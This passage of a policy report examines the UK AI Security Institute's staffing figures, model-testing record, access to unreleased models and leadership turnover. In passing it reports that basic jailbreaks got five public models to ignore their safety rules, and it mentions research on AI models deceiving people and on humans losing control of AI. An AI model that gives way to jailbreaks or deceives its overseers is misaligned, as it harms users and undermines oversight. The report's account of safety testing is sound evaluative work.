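The totals for AISI's own staff are also inconsistent. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advert that closed on 6 April 2026, gives "around 250 staff", while the advert for the director two months later gives "approximately 200". AISI probably didn't lose 50 people that spring. One figure may include contractors, secondees or vacancies, or somebody may have copied an old estimate. The April advert still used the name AISI had dropped more than a year earlier, so perhaps nobody checked every detail. Technical staff made up about half of the institute if the lower total is right, and about 40% if the higher one is.

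These comparisons all use official figures, and all of them mislead:

| Comparison | Apparent change | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher (June 2023) with 200 officials (February 2024) | 200 times as many | Most of the 200 were not researchers; the like-for-like figure is 23 |
| 120 people (December 2023) with 200 officials (February 2024) | Up 67% in ten weeks | The two totals probably cover different teams |
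| 30 researchers (May 2024) with 200 AISI staff (June 2026) | Nearly seven times as many | The later total includes policy and operations staff; technical staff a little more than tripled |
| 200 officials (February 2024) with 200 AISI staff (June 2026) | No growth | The earlier total includes the AI Policy Directorate |
| 250 AISI staff (April 2026) with 200 (June 2026) | Down 20% in two months | The adverts probably counted differently |

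The increase from 120 to 200 is perhaps the easiest to misread, because both figures come from DSIT and both seem to count people working on AI. AISI was adding about three researchers a month, which would account for only six or seven of the extra 80. DSIT may have hired dozens of policy officials that winter, but more likely Munby and Bhatti counted different sets of staff.

The size of the department is uncertain too. Hogarth's first report put DSIT at roughly 1,500 civil servants, and three months later Munby put it at a little over 2,000. Payroll may explain some of the difference. According to the notes to DSIT's published staff tables, the tables include only people on its own payroll, and staff from the former culture and digital ministry would be added when they moved across in spring 2024. Many of the people added that spring had already been working at DSIT for a year, so the increase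 in the tables overstates how many people it hired.

### What DSIT's staff tables can and cannot settle

These tables are less useful for checking AISI's claims than they look, even though the government publishes them regularly and in a standard format. DSIT's *2024-12-31 Organogram (Junior)*, which lists posts below the Senior Civil Service on the date of AISI's target, treats AI policy as a separate unit. One senior post in that unit has the equivalent of 12 full-time Grade 6 officials, 41.5 Grade 7 officials and 11 higher executive officers under it, all in London. These officials belong to the policy profession, so adding them to AISI's researchers would repeat the mistake in the comparisons above.

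The tables also replace small numbers with "<5" to protect people's privacy, which would have hidden the most quoted number in this story, the single researcher in June 2023. They cover only the payroll, so they leave out secondees whose own employers still pay them. A unit with many secondees will look smaller in these tables than in its own announcements.

DSIT separately publishes monthly workforce data, which do include people not on the payroll, but the tables give totals for whole organisations. The April 2026 table (DSIT, 2026) divides payroll staff by grade, with Grades 6 and 7 combined. AISI is part of DSIT and gives its engineers ordinary civil service grades, so a machine learning engineer and a policy manager can appear in the same column.

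The AI Security Institute (AISI) has better records of its own. *People Data Lead*, an advert for an official to run its staff data, lists headcount, joiners, leavers and pay among the things the institute tracks. AISI expects the recruit to replace most of its "manual spreadsheet reporting" within a year, so the older records may be messy. Even so, AISI should be able to work out how many technical researchers it employed on 31 December 2024, and a freedom of information request could probably obtain that number.

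## What the team delivered and how well it kept its staff

The government hired these researchers to test frontier AI models for danger, so how soon they started and how well they did it matter more than how many were hired. Outside organisations helped with several things the Taskforce and AISI announced, so those announcements are weaker evidence about the hired team.

### From demonstrations to testing

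| Date | Output | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Demonstrations in four risk areas at the Bletchley summit | Partners helped to develop them |
| By 13 December 2023 | Tests of some existing models | Unclear |
| By 5 February 2024 | Start of testing before release | Over 20 partners were helping to build the tests |
| May 2024 | Inspect, free software for testing models | AISI presented it as its own platform |
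| 20 May 2024 | First published results, for five public models | Unclear |
| November 2024 | 16 models tested in the first year | AISI ran some tests jointly with the American institute |

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that its researchers had worked "with our partners" on the programme behind the summit demonstrations. One partner, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models might deceive people. Apollo was already helping the Taskforce understand how humans could lose control of AI, the subject of one of the demonstrations. The Taskforce had perhaps 14 researchers of its own, almost all of whom had joined less than five months earlier. The demonstrations are good evidence that the Taskforce could bring specialists together before a deadline, but weak evidence of how good its own staff were.

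In December, Michelle Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AISI had already evaluated some earlier models, which had enabled it to give the demonstrations. It had not tested the next generation because those models were not ready.

Testing models before release was the harder job. On 5 February 2024, less than eight months after his appointment, Hogarth announced that AISI had started doing this "on models from leading AI companies". But in its May report AISI mentioned only one frontier model that it had tested before release, so Hogarth may have been premature in saying "models". The one in the report was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later named as one of the models AISI had tested before release. Two of TIME's sources said the test had found no significant new risks.

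Hogarth wrote that AISI's staff were building the tests with 20 or more outside partners, including Pattern Labs and FutureHouse.

Inspect is better evidence about the people AISI had hired, particularly its software engineers. It lets a tester run the same tasks on different models and compare the results. In *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, Donelan said she had cleared the software for release. Ilott and Leung report that other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it by November 2024. Those developers have plenty of engineers who could write their own tools, so their use of Inspect suggests it was good.

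AISI's first published results covered five models that were already public. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, worked on them. It also reported that its own AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions for a user, had put it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. This was a useful sign of technical skill because AISI was competing with outside teams on a test it had not written.

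By its first anniversary AISI had tested 16 models. Ilott and Leung describe three methods:

- automated tests that put hundreds of questions to a model
- sessions in which experts on a particular threat probe the model in depth
- trials that measure whether access to AI makes people better at potentially harmful tasks

They also warned that the tests were not safety certificates and that AISI could not publish all the results. According to TIME, AISI tested at least three of the 16 models before launch: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 13 may already have been public when AISI tested them.

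A minister said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025. AISI therefore tested about as many models in its second year as in its first, although its team had grown. The number of models tested is a poor measure of output, however, because a test can be a few hours of automated questions or weeks of work by experts.

By 2026 AISI could test an important model quickly. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times.

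It is harder to establish whether this work makes AI safer. TIME judged in January 2025 that AISI had not yet proved it could make AI safer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times in 2026 that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. AISI also says it has brought about "concrete safety improvements". Both claims are plausible, but they come from AISI itself.

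Some of its staff also taught other officials. Peter Wallich, a former AI risk adviser at AISI, worked with a colleague to develop a training course that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Neil Lawrence warned the Lords in 2023 that central teams of experts struggle to spread what they know, and the course is some evidence that AISI was trying to share its knowledge.

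### The Commons committee's verdict

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises DSIT, published its assessment in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024. The MPs credited those involved with setting AISI up quickly and praised its "impressive and growing team of researchers and technical experts". They urged the next government to let AISI keep recruiting the people it needed.

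Six of the committee's 11 members belonged to the governing Conservative Party, four were Labour and one was from the Scottish National Party, so the praise had some opposition support. However, the report was not an audit, and its account of the staff cites the three progress reports in which Hogarth had described his own recruits.

The MPs were more worried about access to models. Politico had reported in April that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, had already asked Donelan in the Commons whether AISI had access to the models that companies were about to launch, and whether they had changed any at its request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), she replied that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and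 after deployment, but would not go into specifics.

The committee said the reports, if true, would undermine AISI's mission. It asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings and say whether the developers had made changes. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access.

Labour was in power by the time the government replied. The government agreed that Britain needed a law on AI and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies with the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But ministers remained reluctant to give details. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind, the minister answered that the government "does not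 give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

### Why better hiring could not secure access

However many researchers DSIT hired, it depended on AI companies for access to unreleased models, because the companies own the models and no British law obliges them to share them. AISI's testers access these models through the companies' own computers. TIME describes a compromise in which the companies keep no logs of the tests and the testers enter no classified information. For example, testers can check whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless virus, since much of the same knowledge applies.

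Irving told TIME that with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments needed to rule out risks could happen only inside the companies. AISI also lacked the expertise and infrastructure to examine a model's weights for dangers. Hiring could have supplied the expertise, but the new specialists would still have needed a company to hand over the weights of its best models.

A voluntary arrangement also affects how AISI behaves. Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and added that this was hard to avoid without legal powers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said that AISI had world-class technical capacity but still relied on the companies' cooperation, and called for a regulator that could compel them to provide access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).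 That October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

Hiring probably helped AISI slightly in getting access to models. Companies have more reason to share a model with testers who find real faults and report them privately. Several other countries have set up similar institutes, yet AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos. But Anthropic gave that access voluntarily, and AISI could not insist on it, however good its team was.

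### Other government AI teams

The closest British comparison is the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for public services. It began in November 2023 with 30 staff and had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff, out of a planned 70, at the start of September 2024 (Trendall, 2024, *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*). That is a net gain of about 1.3 people a month, while AISI added two or three technical researchers a month for much of the same period.

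AISI paid more, which may explain some of the difference. In early 2025 the Incubator advertised a lead engineer job at up to £103,924, about £31,000 less than AISI's top package in 2024. The Incubator also moved from the Cabinet Office and Downing Street to DSIT after the 2024 election, which probably made recruitment harder.

Still, the two units were hiring different people. The Incubator's figure includes product managers and designers, while AISI's covers only technical researchers. Engineers who can build a useful tool for a hospital are also much easier to find than people who can judge whether an unreleased model might help someone make a weapon. The Incubator should therefore have had the easier task, so AISI's faster growth is fairly impressive.

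The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less money. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute would receive about $10 million that year, while the British government had backed AISI with £360 million, or about $480 million. The British figure appears to be a total rather than an annual amount, but even spread over ten years, it would be almost five times as much a year.

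Political support for the American institute was also less secure. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 put its future in doubt, whereas AISI had survived a change of government that summer. Chris Fall resigned as the American institute's director in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

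The American institute had roughly a tenth of AISI's budget, yet in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before release. Both companies are American, so they had good reason to cooperate with the US government regardless of how many researchers its institute employed.

The European Union's AI Office offers less basis for comparison. Donelan told MPs in December 2023 that people in Brussels had said it would not be fully functional for two to three years. She was defending her decision not to legislate and had an interest in making Britain look quick. The AI Office has to enforce a law as well as evaluate models, so a slow start would not show that the EU was worse at hiring researchers.

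### When two-year terms run out

AISI hired many of its early researchers on terms of up to two years. These terms would have ended by July 2025 for researchers who joined in July 2023, and by May 2026 for anyone already on the team in May 2024. To keep a researcher longer, DSIT generally had to get the Civil Service Commission's approval, or the researcher had to win a new post in open competition.

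AISI's published headcounts include only the people in post on a given date, so they do not show how many stayed. They do allow a rough estimate of how many people AISI had to hire. If nobody left between May 2024 and June 2026, the team needed about 70 recruits to grow as it did, or nearly three a month. If all 30 researchers in post in May 2024 left, it needed about 100, or four a month. The true figure could be higher, since some people probably joined and left in between.

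Short terms become more of a problem as a team grows. If everyone leaves after two years, a team of 30 loses 15 people a year and has to hire slightly more than one a month to stay the same size, while a team of 100 loses 50 a year and has to hire about four a month. AISI has typically grown by about three people a month, so at its present size it would have to hire faster than that just to replace the people who left. Extending people's terms or making their jobs permanent would save it more recruiting work now than in 2024.

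Some staff never meant to stay long and, according to The New York Times, described their time at AISI as a "tour of duty". Short stays help AISI recruit, because it cannot match AI companies' pay and more people can afford to give up a large salary for two years than for ten. New arrivals also bring recent knowledge of how the companies work. But AISI's tests took thousands of hours to build, and people who leave take some of that experience with them.

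The next large group of terms will end in 2027, two years after AISI made 15 or more appointments under its class approval.

### Leaders who moved on

Three of the people who built AISI left their full-time posts there in 2025 and 2026. Ollie Ilott left first, to become DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. A year later he was appointed to lead a new AI Taskforce, unrelated to Hogarth's, in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

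Irving announced his departure in 2026, after about two years in post. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls the job his favourite to date and gives family reasons for leaving. He also writes that friction with government had "in many ways reduced over time". He says this is because people in government tend to allow a team more freedom when it gets results from doing things differently.

This is encouraging, especially since Hogarth had invited readers in May 2024 to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". But Irving was also recruiting his successor in the post, and he planned to stay on as an adviser. A research director with direct access to senior officials also probably meets less friction than an engineer.

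Jade Leung was the third to go. She stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, almost three years after she joined. She also gave up her full-time role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She became AISI's vice-chair, an adviser to Ilott's new taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

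Irving and Leung had both come from frontier AI companies, and neither announced a return to one. Irving was starting a non-profit to research AI alignment. Their moves are a counterexample to the fear that the companies would hire everyone back, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

AISI still had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, nine months after Ilott's move. In June 2026 it advertised for two equal co-leaders. The director would run policy, national security and operations for £100,000 to £162,500. The other co-leader, whose job is described in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, would lead the science for £230,000 to £240,000. The gap reflects how much more the companies would offer a leading researcher than a senior official.

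In its job adverts, the AI Security Institute (AISI) expected its director to stay for at least three years but its chief research officer for only one, and neither commitment was binding. AISI may have thought a leading researcher would not promise more. Still, someone who left after a year would barely have had time to set a research programme and hire people to carry it out.

By 30 November 2026, AISI's two directors were de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnikell had been the Taskforce's head of safety in 2023, so at least one of the original civil servants had stayed and become a director.

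### Obstacles that remained

Wallich, who now works for an AI safety non-profit, gave GovInsider a less positive account than Irving's. He said that rigid promotion structures in the British government can frustrate staff. Security clearance can take a long time, and its residence rules can prevent experts who are new to Britain from sharing what they know in classified settings. This is a serious limitation for a team with many foreign researchers and close links to the intelligence agencies.

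Wallich also criticised name-blind recruitment, which hides candidates' identities from those who sift the applications, and standardised panels, which assess everyone in the same way. Both practices are meant to make hiring fairer, but he thought they could make it harder to recognise people with rare technical skills. In a field this small, seeing a researcher's name may lead an expert to their published work, which is useful evidence of ability, but it may also lead the expert to favour a friend.

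Wallich is only one former official, but his complaints fit the rest of the evidence. Class approvals let AISI make an offer sooner, but they don't speed up a researcher's clearance or promotion afterwards. An engineer below the senior leadership can receive a package of at most £145,000, and a slow promotion also means a long wait for a raise.
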